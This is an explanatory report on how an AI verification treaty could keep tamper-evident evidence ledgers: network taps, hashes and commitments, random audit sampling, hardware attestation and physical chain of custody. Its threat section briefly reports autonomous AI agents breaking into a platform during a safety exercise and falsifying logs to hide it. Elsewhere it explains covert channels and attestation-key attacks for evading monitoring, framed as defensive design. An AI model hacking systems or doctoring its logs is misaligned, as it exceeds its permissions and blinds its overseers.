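# Evidence ledgers and chain of custody in an AI verification treaty

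## What a treaty record must prove, and who might want to change it

An AI verification treaty is an agreement in which states limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) and give one another the means to check compliance. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have worked out in some detail how this checking might work, mostly by monitoring the specialised chips that run large AI systems, since inspectors can count and guard chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the party whose data centres and records are under examination the Prover, and the party or body that checks the Prover's claims the Verifier. In a treaty between equals, each state takes both roles.

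Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to restrain their own AI programmes if they cannot tell whether rivals are doing the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage.

Verification produces evidence such as captured network traffic, logs, storage drives, seals, and inspectors' notes. Somebody has to keep this material, perhaps for decades, and later convince a suspicious government that nobody altered it. The chain of custody documents who held each piece of evidence, when, under what protection, and what they did to it. The ledger lists these events and the inspectors' findings in order. Every party holds a copy and may add entries, but may not change or remove old ones.

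### Where AI agreements stand in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though about steps far short of a treaty. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), traces the talks to a first high-level meeting on AI dangers near San Francisco in 2023. A follow-up in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. But that November, in Peru, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments.

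In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents. Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a notification system, not comprehensive governance.

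Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese state news agency gave a looser version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (relayed in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

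The engineering of verification is further along than the diplomacy. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in verification being adopted. It is running a pilot on a rack of AI chips, and the startup Lucid Computing operates a test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes its findings, including failures.

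### What the draft treaty requires

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI. The first of two versions, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Both would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and monitor those above 10^22.

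Both versions require a state to report each monitored run before it starts, with the training code and an estimate of the computation. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the state must also file a register of its AI chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The treaty agency may demand chain-of-custody records for transfers, and a certificate records the destruction of each discarded chip.

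The versions differ on confidentiality. In the earlier one, the agency keeps what it learns about declared runs confidential unless it decides that a run broke the treaty, in which case it gives every party enough information to judge. Under *Article X* of that draft, inspectors must also pass on only what is pertinent to the treaty. Scher and colleagues instead have the technical body share information about declared runs with the United States and China, so that each can verify independently. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a monitored run in writing, on site, and they may not take storage devices or data away.

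Under that last rule, if the raw evidence stays in the Prover's building, a shared ledger can hold only a fingerprint of the evidence or a statement about it. The reporting article in both versions covers protection of the files themselves only briefly. Staff access to run data is logged, and the treaty body "will maintain robust security practices".

Two searches in late 2026, one of research preprints and one of the wider web, found no AI treaty proposal that specifies a ledger together with custody thresholds and time-locks. A custody threshold is the number of keyholders who must act together. A time-lock blocks an action until a set date or triggers it on that date. The searches may have missed such a proposal, and governments do not publish everything they draft.

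Some existing work comes close to an evidence ledger for an AI treaty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* recommends audit trails that are hard to falsify but doesn't give a design for one. Harack and colleagues include a "model tenancy ledger attestation" in an appendix of further verification mechanisms. *NovaFabric* (2026) is a system for keeping tamper-evident records of what AI agents did, but it wasn't designed for a treaty. The closest design is for nuclear warheads. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose giving each warhead a "passport" to which its owner adds an entry whenever someone moves, repairs or dismantles it. The rival state immediately receives a sealed version of each entry and can later demand to see selected fields. The team behind the idea showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

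### One record, from declaration to judgement

An invented case makes the stages easier to follow. It is an illustration, and nobody has proposed this exact arrangement.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have signed a treaty limiting AI training. A has one monitored data centre. Three neutral custodians, acceptable to both states, hold keys and keep copies of the ledger alongside A and B. Every quarter B, the Verifier, draws 3,000 records at random from those captured at the data centre, and A, the Prover, must substantiate each one. One quarter's sample includes a slice of network traffic from 14 March.

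A acts first. Its government has declared the site and the chips in it, and has said that the chips run an approved model to answer customers' requests. This declaration has not yet been verified.

The evidence stage here follows Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft published to attract criticism. Network taps, devices attached to the data centre's cables, turn the passing traffic into short fingerprints, which both states store. Only A keeps the traffic itself, which is full of customer data and trade secrets. A also writes a manifest matching fingerprints to jobs.

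When B draws the 14 March record, A must feed the original traffic into an isolated computing environment inside A's own facility. One computer that A trusts and another that B trusts each check the traffic against its fingerprint, then rerun the computation to see whether it gives the same output. The computers compare their results, and no result leaves the environment unless they match. In the invented case, inspectors then sign a certified finding that states the result and its uncertainty.

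A certified finding does not settle whether A kept or broke the treaty. If the rerun gives a different output, A may have lied about the job or declared the wrong settings, or a machine may have failed. Cankaya leaves determining the cause to a procedure that the parties must agree on beforehand.

Judging compliance is a political act, and it falls to other people. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, a worried state notifies the state it suspects, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If this doesn't resolve the concern, an Executive Council of 15 states can take up the matter, decide whether a violation occurred, and respond with anything from extra monitoring to a call for sanctions. In Scher and colleagues' version, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only by consensus, so an accused member could presumably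 block action against itself. In practice, each state would reach its own conclusion, so it matters more that both work from the same record.

Perry and Zhukov use a hypothetical to show what the record establishes and what is left to judgement. Treaty rules allow a warhead 72 to 80 hours to cross Russia by train, and a blizzard delays it by 24 hours. Russia cannot produce the usual proof that the journey obeyed the rules, so it files an entry flagged as an exception and gives the reason. The record establishes that the train was late and that Russia attributed the delay to a blizzard. The United States decides whether to believe that explanation, and if it is not satisfied, a joint commission decides.

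### Who might tamper, and how

The Prover has the most obvious motive to change the record, which is to hide violations. The Verifier might invent evidence to justify sanctions, or use the inspection equipment to steal secrets. An honest Prover therefore needs a trustworthy record as much as the Verifier does. Cankaya assumes that both sides are states with the best hackers in the world. A custodian could also give in to pressure from a larger neighbour. AI agents might tamper with records too. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

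There are eight basic ways to damage a record.

| Threat | In the invented case | Property that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Alter | A edits the 14 March traffic after B has drawn it | Integrity: the content is what it was when first recorded |
| Backdate | A approves a model in June and dates the approval March | Integrity of time and order |
| Delete | A custodian drops the entry for a failed check | Completeness: nothing is missing from the sequence |
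| Omit | A routes a job around the taps, so no entry ever exists | Completeness, in a harder sense |
| Fabricate | B inserts a tap reading that no tap produced | Authenticity: the entry comes from its stated source |
| Disown | A denies having filed a chip count | Non-repudiation: the author cannot deny authorship |
| Withhold | A refuses to produce the original traffic | Availability: those entitled to the record can get it |
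| Show different versions | A custodian shows B one ledger and A another | Consistency: every reader sees the same history |

Omission is the hardest of these to counter. A ledger can reveal a gap in a numbered series, but not an event that no instrument recorded. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing as separate tasks, and for the second they rely partly on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems, has the same limit. Its checks cover the records supplied and do not prove that those records include every relevant event.

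Guarding against backdating requires a clock that both sides accept. Commercial systems such as *NovaFabric* get a signed timestamp from an outside authority, but rival states may not trust any such authority. Cankaya also does not want the taps to send timestamps, because a dishonest device could hide stolen information in the last digits. He proposes that each side record when the fingerprints arrive.

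A system that protects the integrity of its records often cannot guarantee their availability. In the logging system of *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a middleman can stop a user from retrieving a record but cannot pass off an altered one as genuine. If the ledger service crashes, it may lose its keys, and its replacement cannot authenticate the old log. A treaty could not tolerate that weakness. Lost data and keys cannot be recovered mathematically, so availability depends on several parties holding spare copies.

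All of this has to work without exposing what A is entitled to keep secret. Perry and Zhukov list confidentiality first among their security requirements, ahead of integrity and non-repudiation.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns data of any size, from a single word to a film or a month of network traffic, into a fingerprint of fixed length. With SHA-256, an American standard, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter to a capital changes the whole fingerprint. Anyone who holds the old fingerprint can later compute a new one from the data and compare the two to see whether the data have changed.

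Now suppose that A wants to fix the number of chips in its data centre as of 1 January without telling B what it is. Publishing the hash of the number will not do. If B knows that the building holds at most 100,000 chips, it can hash every number up to 100,000 on a laptop in moments and look for the match. So A first picks a long random number r, joins it to the chip count m, and publishes

C = H(r ‖ m),

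where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". C is a commitment. In July A can open it by revealing r and m, and B recomputes the hash and compares.

A sound commitment has two properties, which Perry and Zhukov define in the standard way. It is hiding if B cannot work out m from C. It is binding if A cannot later open C to a different number. Binding holds only as long as A cannot find two inputs with the same hash, and rival governments may each suspect the other's favourite hash function of a secret flaw. Perry and Zhukov therefore run every input through both an American function and a Russian one and join the results:

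H(x) = H_US(x) ‖ H_RU(x).

To cheat, a state would have to find two inputs that collide under both functions. Using two functions protects binding better than it protects hiding, because if either function leaked its input, the other could not prevent the leak.

C alone does not show who published it, so A adds a digital signature. A has two keys, one secret and one public, and computes the signature from the message and the secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce it. If A signs C along with the date, B cannot forge a commitment in A's name, and A cannot easily deny having made it. A could still claim that a thief had used its key, so the treaty needs rules on who issues keys and how a party reports a stolen one.

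These tools deal with alteration, forgery by outsiders and most denials. But as *AIREP* notes, a key holder can still put a valid signature on a false report. If A had 9,000 chips on 1 January and committed to a count of 6,000, the tools would preserve the false count, and only an inspector with access to the building could expose it.

### The adversary who fears exposure

How strong the protection must be depends on the opponent. Cryptographers traditionally assumed one of two kinds. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should. A malicious party will break any rule, and defending against it takes a lot of computation. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell added a third, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat in any way but does not want to get caught.

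This describes a state inside a treaty rather well, and Cankaya builds his system around it. Cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If A would lose ten times as much from exposure as it could gain by cheating, a detection chance of just over one in ten is enough. Repeated audits also make detection more likely. If the chance is one in ten per quarter and each audit is independent of the others, a state that cheats every quarter has only a 43 percent chance of escaping detection for two years. B therefore needs only a random sample of 3,000 records.

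This reasoning depends on how much exposure would hurt the cheating state. A state that expects a decisive advantage, or that plans to leave the treaty anyway, may not mind getting caught, and then even certain detection will not deter it. Exposure also does less harm if B cannot prove its case to third countries. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes schemes that help with this by letting honest parties who detect cheating produce a certificate that publicly proves who cheated without revealing their own private data.

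A covert adversary may also tamper with the equipment and the records. A tamper-proof object can't be altered, while a tamper-evident one shows when it has been. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft lists "tamper-proof cameras" among its verification methods, but Cankaya doubts that engineers will soon be able to protect a device fully against a capable state, and he wants cameras, sensors or guards watching the verification hardware as well. Digital records can't be made tamper-proof, since A can always edit the copy on its own machines. They can be made tamper-evident, but only if B holds something to check them against. In *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that work for different people, each side countersigns and keeps the latest fingerprint of the other's ledger. If A held the only copy of a ledger that it alone signed, it could rewrite an entry and recompute every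 later fingerprint without leaving a trace. With a countersigned fingerprint in its own files, B can see that the rewritten history doesn't match.

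## Capturing evidence at a data centre and fixing it with hashes

Random checks deter cheating only if A cannot tell in advance which records B will examine. If A knew, it could make those 3,000 records accurate and falsify the rest. So before B draws its sample, instruments must capture all the traffic and both states must store hashes of it. Cankaya describes the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after".

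### From the cable to two matching lists

The taps sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world. In a data centre used for inference (running finished models to answer customers' requests), the group can be as small as a few hundred chips. The design assumes that the servers have no other way to communicate outside the group, and guards and inspectors must ensure this.

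On 14 March a customer's question enters A's data centre. The answer leaves a little later, mixed with file transfers, maintenance sessions and other customers' traffic. The tap cuts this stream into groups of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) without sorting it, hashes the contents of each group and sends out the hash. Cankaya wants the tap to do almost nothing else. He would wire its logic into the hardware so that an attacker has no software to reprogram.

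This arrangement should worry A, because B relies on a device that has access to A's secrets. The two states can't solve the problem by agreeing on a chip that both trust, because researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing its chemistry slightly, without adding any circuitry that an inspector could find. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

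Cankaya therefore has A and B both trust an optical splitter. In its simplest form, this is a pair of glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. It has no electronics, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. A splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives A and B the same stream of hashes. A has its own copy of the traffic, so it recomputes each hash and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.

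The tap could still leak secrets through tiny changes in the timing or wavelength of its light. To prevent this, A adds a repeater, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, released on A's schedule. But the repeater could alter the hashes, so another splitter, placed after it, sends a copy back to B's device, which compares the copy with what it sent.

Both states store the hashes and record when each arrived. Because they hold the same list, A cannot later swap in edited traffic for 14 March, and B cannot invent a reading. B would notice if the stream stopped, but a few missing hashes would be harder to spot. Cankaya raises the possibility of having the taps sign a running summary of all the hashes so far.

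As long as A keeps the plaintext (the original traffic in readable form) or can reproduce it exactly, B can challenge any stored hash, even years later and using analysis software that did not exist in March. A cheating state would therefore have to hide the evidence from future methods as well as present ones.

### The manifest

B cannot tell from a list of hashes what data they represent. The hashes do not even line up with the boundaries between documents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tap that hashes 150 packets at a time. Each packet carries one token, which is a word or piece of a word written by an AI model. If the model gives one answer of 120 tokens and another of 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the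 remaining 40.

A's manifest is an index of what the hashes represent. Cankaya describes two versions. The public one gives B rough labels, for instance that one range of hashes corresponds to an answer to a prompt and another to a file download, so B can challenge the answers and ignore the downloads. B doesn't have to trust the labels, because the auditing environment checks them against the actual traffic.

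The private manifest stays with A until a challenge. It holds the details that an auditor needs to repeat a computation exactly:

- the model of chip
- the exact model weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training
- the way A divided the work among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, which is the number of requests that the chips processed together

Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. An auditor who knows these five things can reproduce the order. Of the five, only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, and it can be logged as a single whole number.

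A can't change the traffic records captured by the taps, but it writes the manifest that explains them. If A could wait until B had drawn its records before writing the manifest, it could look for an innocent explanation that fits each one. A treaty should therefore require A to publish a hash of the private manifest too, perhaps daily, before B can draw any record from that day.

### The Secure Gateway Device

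Cankaya and colleagues presented a more detailed tap design, the Secure Gateway Device, at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The device sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, so it hashes readable content.

The device also has to stop A from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. Otherwise A could run a forbidden job and smuggle out the results. For example, every internet connection carries a port number that the sender can choose freely. Choosing between 5000 and 5001 sends one secret bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second.

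The device overwrites such fields with random numbers. Whoever chose those numbers could hide a message in them, so A and B choose them together. Each commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the device then combines the two. If either side chose at random, the result is random. The device also briefly holds packets back and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information that A could hide in their timing.

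B might be able to guess the data behind A's hashes, because they don't include a secret random number like the one that protected A's chip count in the earlier example. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, B could hash all 200,000 possibilities and look up every token that A's models wrote. Longer passages are harder to guess, but perhaps only 1,000 tokens are likely to come next at any point in a text. On that assumption, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could try every likely sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message. Hashing 100 packets together would also solve the problem.

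Their storage estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with every token in its own 200-byte message. Over a year A would have to keep

2 × 10^8 tokens per second × 200 bytes × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^18 bytes,

or about 1,260 petabytes. B would have to store about 200 petabytes of hashes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, A's drives would cost about €22.5 million, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. More sensible packaging could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude. The figure covers only the drives, however, and only one copy of one year's traffic.

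One large leak remains, in the models' answers. If an auditor cannot repeat an answer exactly, it has to tolerate small differences, and A can hide about 0.1 bits per token within that tolerance. In the worst case, where A controls every answer, 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would shrink the leak towards zero.

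Cankaya and colleagues leave much of the verification system out of scope. Their device does not replay computations, determine whether a job was legal, guard the building, look for undeclared chips, or limit secret messages coming in. It has access only to the traffic between the data centre and the outside world, so a hidden job could run inside undetected if A did not need to send out much of the result.

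Nobody has built the device yet, but its components exist. Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange operator used 60 commercial tapping devices to capture and timestamp its trading traffic in Frankfurt. However, an exchange does not expect to face a hostile government. A demonstration model would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. More broadly, Harack and colleagues expect that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, using single-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked.

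### How many records B has to check

Suppose that a fraction p of A's records are false. If B picks one record at random, the chance that it is sound is 1 − p. If B picks k records independently, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − p)^k. The chance that B finds at least one false record is therefore

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the invented case, B checks 3,000 records. If one record in a thousand is false, then

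P(detect) = 1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95.

Cankaya works out the result for several sample sizes.

| Records checked | Chance of catching a 1% rate of false records | Chance of catching a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

B needs about 3/p checks for a 95 percent chance of detecting cheating that occurs at rate p. This number does not depend on the total number of records, so B needs no more checks at a huge data centre than at a small one to detect the same rate of cheating.

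The same rate of false records hides more computation in a larger data centre, though. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an NVIDIA H100 manages in training, and false records take up a proportionate share of chip time. In a centre with 9,000 chips, 0.1 percent of a quarter's work is about 3 × 10^22 operations, far below the 10^24 at which MIRI's draft treaties would ban a training run. In a centre with a million chips, it is about 3 × 10^24, or three times the limit. So the treaty should set the sample size by how much hidden computation would matter, and 3,000 checks a quarter would be too few for very large sites.

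A clean audit means that if at least one record in a thousand had been false, B would have found a false one at least 95 times out of 100. It doesn't mean that A is 95 percent likely to be honest. The audit will nearly always miss an isolated false record. If A falsifies one record out of ten million, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.03 percent chance of including it.

The formula also works only if the parties ensure that B chooses at random, in a way that A cannot predict. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking whether scientists trained a model the way they claim, takes its random choice from a number that does not exist until the scientist has committed to the records. The hash of the next block on a blockchain would work. Two states could instead use the coin-flip method of the Secure Gateway Device, provided that they treat a refusal to reveal a number as a failed audit. Otherwise A could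 back out whenever it disliked the draw.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If checks detect only a fraction d of the false records they examine, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − pd)^k. If d is one half, B's 3,000 checks have only a 78 percent chance of detecting a 0.1 percent rate, and B would need about 6,000 checks to get back to 95 percent. Missed records are a serious concern when the check involves judgement, such as deciding whether a conversation was part of a fraud.

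Finally, the formula covers only traffic that the taps captured. If A has routed a tenth of its work around them, B can check every record in the ledger and find nothing wrong.

### Evidence from training runs

These taps suit inference better than training. A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so either the perimeter has to enclose the entire cluster or the taps have to monitor the internal cables. Baker and colleagues put the traffic at around 100 gigabytes a second between servers and at terabytes a second between individual chips and their memory. Their taps record random samples of this data instead of hashing all of it. Random sampling prevents A from predicting which moments a tap will record, but it leaves B unable to check the missed moments later.

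Another approach uses snapshots, or checkpoints, that the trainer saves during the run. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and each snapshot stores the weights at one moment. An auditor with two snapshots and the data that A used between them can repeat the steps from the first and check whether they lead to the second.

Under *SciCheck*, the scientist combines the snapshots from each pass through the training data into a Merkle tree and records its root on a ledger. A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes, and the root is the single top value, which commits to everything below it. The random draw then selects segments of the run for checking, and the scientist keeps those and deletes the others. Deleting the rest saves a great deal of storage, but under a treaty it would prevent B from returning to the run years later with better tools.

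*OVIG* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which the provider commits to the state of the model at regular intervals and a committee replays intervals on its own device. Long intervals weaken the sampling. If a run has 100,000 steps and A commits every 1,000 steps, there are 100 intervals. If A cheated in only one of them, B would have to replay 95 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it, which for a frontier training run would take almost as much compute as the run itself. Shorter intervals reduce the compute needed for each check, but A then has to store more snapshots.

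B also has to know that the record belongs to the right model. A could train one model legally, keep a perfect transcript, and then deploy a different one. The procedure in *Training Witnesses* (2026) therefore checks that a fingerprint of the final weights appears in the transcript. It also checks the training steps against an algorithm the trainer declared beforehand. In a treaty, B could then use the inference taps to check that A's customers receive answers from that model.

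### Self-reports

The easiest evidence to obtain is A's own account of what its chips did. This proves little on its own, but a false report gives inspectors something specific to disprove. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using such reports for "compute accounting". A keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run, and B checks its accuracy, partly by rerunning some of the jobs. A then has to show that the chips had too little time left for a forbidden training run.

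The spare time has to be small. A centre with 9,000 chips has about 19.4 million chip-hours in a quarter. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 3.6 percent of the total. If A could explain only 95 percent of its chip time, the other 5 percent would be enough for a banned run. B therefore needs the register to be nearly complete as well as accurate.

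### Signed logs and stolen keys

A's chips might also produce the evidence themselves. Many modern processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed to stop even the computer's owner from reading or altering it. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a statement of the software it loaded at launch. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the signature traces back to the manufacturer, so a distant party can check what a machine is running before trusting it.

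This is attractive for a treaty because if every AI chip kept a signed log of its work, B could check compliance without taps or replays, and A would reveal very little. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the case for such hardware compelling but acknowledges widespread doubts about whether the technology could hold up in a treaty. The major AI services don't yet offer it in the form a treaty would need. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no attested inference in the model APIs of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, although NVIDIA's chips support the underlying technology.

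Recent security research has damaged the case for relying on hardware attestation. Anyone who extracts the secret key inside the processor can sign false statements. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which required physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000. With the keys, they could pass NVIDIA's attestation checks while running AI work with no protection. They say their results affect nearly all server versions of this technology on the market.

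The makers do not promise to stop such attacks. In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Some systems for making attested claims about AI models, such as *PAL*M* (2026), also exclude physical attacks.

An attacker does not always need physical access to forge an attestation report. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that on one older generation of AMD server processors, an attacker can use software alone to forge valid reports for any version of the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. A forged report can therefore show the latest security fixes as installed when the owner has not installed them. They demonstrated the attack only on that generation.

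If a chip's signing key leaks, a valid signature on a log entry still proves that somebody with the key signed it, but no longer proves that a genuine chip did the work recorded there. The parties usually won't know when the key leaked, so discovering a leak casts doubt on every entry signed with it, including the accurate ones. Storing hashes early helps only partly. If B stored a hash of an entry in March, A cannot change that entry in June without B being able to detect it, but A may already have had the key in March and signed a false entry.

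Chuang and colleagues report that some users now check that the hardware is in a secure location, or accept only specific processors they know are in one. These checks make sense for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company and trusts the company to keep strangers out. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that the guarantee then depends entirely on the data centre preventing unauthorised access. Under a treaty, the data centre's owner, A, is also the party with a reason to extract the keys. Location checks would protect B only if B's guards or cameras watched the machines too.

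Even a perfect trusted environment doesn't protect data once the computer writes it to disk, as *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* notes, so the log needs separate encryption and integrity checks. Cankaya concludes that a treaty should not rest on any single chain of trust, which seems right for the hardware on the market in 2026. Attested logs can add evidence, but B should not accept them in place of taps and physical inspection.

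### False, missing and undeclared records

Hashes fix what the taps recorded, whether or not it was truthful. A might run an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as planning a cyberattack, and label the job as customer service. The hash will match, and a replay will reproduce the output exactly. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect. He proposes having software in the auditing environment read the content of the sampled jobs, but this again relies on checks that miss some violations.

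The taps also can't show what the chips were doing when no traffic passed. Cankaya suggests also using memory challenges, in which B fills all of a machine's memory with random data and then demands randomly chosen pieces back within a very short time. If the machine answers correctly in time, it had no room for a hidden program. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their built-in drives would take hours. However, as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can tell whether an answer came from one server's memory or from its neighbour's.

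Undeclared computers are a bigger problem, because they leave no entry at all. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that as dangerous AI needs less computing power, finding these computers is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable. The research group Epoch AI has located the facilities that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it searched only for large facilities. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

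Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about new chips. Very few companies can make them, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building. If this worked, the parties would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. The ledger would then need an entry for every chip as well as every job, so that B could compare the number of chips leaving the factories with the number covered by the taps.

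Another weakness is that only A holds the plaintext, so it could delete incriminating traffic and blame a broken drive. Under Cankaya's rules, A fails the challenge if it cannot produce the traffic, so deletion gains it little. But an honest A could also fail because of broken drives. To have a 99 percent chance of passing 3,000 checks without a missing record, A can lose only about three records in a million. The storage estimate for the Secure Gateway Device implies about 45,000 drives. If one drive in a hundred fails each year, A will lose 450 drives a year and, without a backup, about 1 percent of its records. So A needs at least two copies, which doubles the €22.5 million. Since Cankaya's design forbids confidential data from leaving the monitored facility, even in encrypted form, both copies would have to stay on the same site, where one fire could destroy them.

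### The cost of exact replay

Critics of Cankaya's draft have objected that exact replay would place a heavy burden on ordinary work. To get identical results twice, an operator has to control every part of the system, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips and any custom code, because a single unpredictable component can change the result. Some of the software belongs to outside vendors, so the operator can't rewrite it, and any update might break reproducibility without warning. If monitored computers become slow and awkward to use, even honest companies will want to move their work to unmonitored ones.

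Cankaya replies that the burden is smaller than it looks. In his view, an operator can avoid the few operations whose result depends on which chip finishes first, and log the five details in the private manifest. An auditor can then reproduce the original arithmetic in software, even on different hardware. He has demonstrated this with a small language model, using a program he has not optimised for speed. Cankaya and colleagues also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in 2026 released code that makes its frontier model's answers exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

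This is a good answer for inference, and at least one critic has accepted it. It is a weaker answer for training, where each step builds on the one before and an auditor needs a stored snapshot to start from. *SciCheck* measures how far the replay ends from the recorded weights and allows for small rounding differences, so the results need not be identical. But the parties then have to agree on how much difference to allow, and a dishonest trainer can cheat within that margin. A first treaty could reasonably require exact replay only for inference, and test finished models directly until the methods for checking training improve.

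## Keeping custody of devices, storage media and samples

Hashes can show whether data has been altered, but not whether somebody has swapped a chip or opened a tap. An AI treaty would produce plenty of physical evidence, and each item needs a chain of custody. For example, B might want to dismantle a tap that has behaved oddly, send a chip to specialists, or examine the disk from a security camera.

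### The custody record

A custody record lists every occasion on which an object changed hands or somebody opened it. Police forces keep similar records for exhibits in criminal trials. Each entry should give:

- an identifier, usually a serial number
- the number of any seal, and a hash of the contents if the object stores data
- the place and time
- who released the object and who received it
- the reason
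- the object's condition
- the signatures of both people

Suppose, in the invented case, that a camera watches the cabinet containing the taps, and its recording for 2 February is missing 40 minutes. A says the camera failed. B suspects that somebody opened the cabinet and then erased the footage. The two states agree to send the camera's disk to a joint laboratory staffed by both. The disk holds footage of the cabinet and no customer data, so A has little reason to object. Scher and colleagues' treaty text would forbid even this transfer, because it bars inspectors from taking storage devices away.

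The main fields of the record might look like this:

| Time and place | Released by | Received by | Reason | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February, 10:10, camera room | A's site manager | One inspector from each state | Missing 40 minutes | Working; hash recorded; each state adds a seal |
| 4 February, 11:30, main gate | The two inspectors | First driver | Transport | Both seals intact |
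| 4 February, 17:45, laboratory | Second driver | Laboratory clerk | Storage overnight | Both seals intact |
| 5 February, 09:00, laboratory | Laboratory clerk | One examiner from each state | Copying and analysis | Seals intact, then cut; hash matches |

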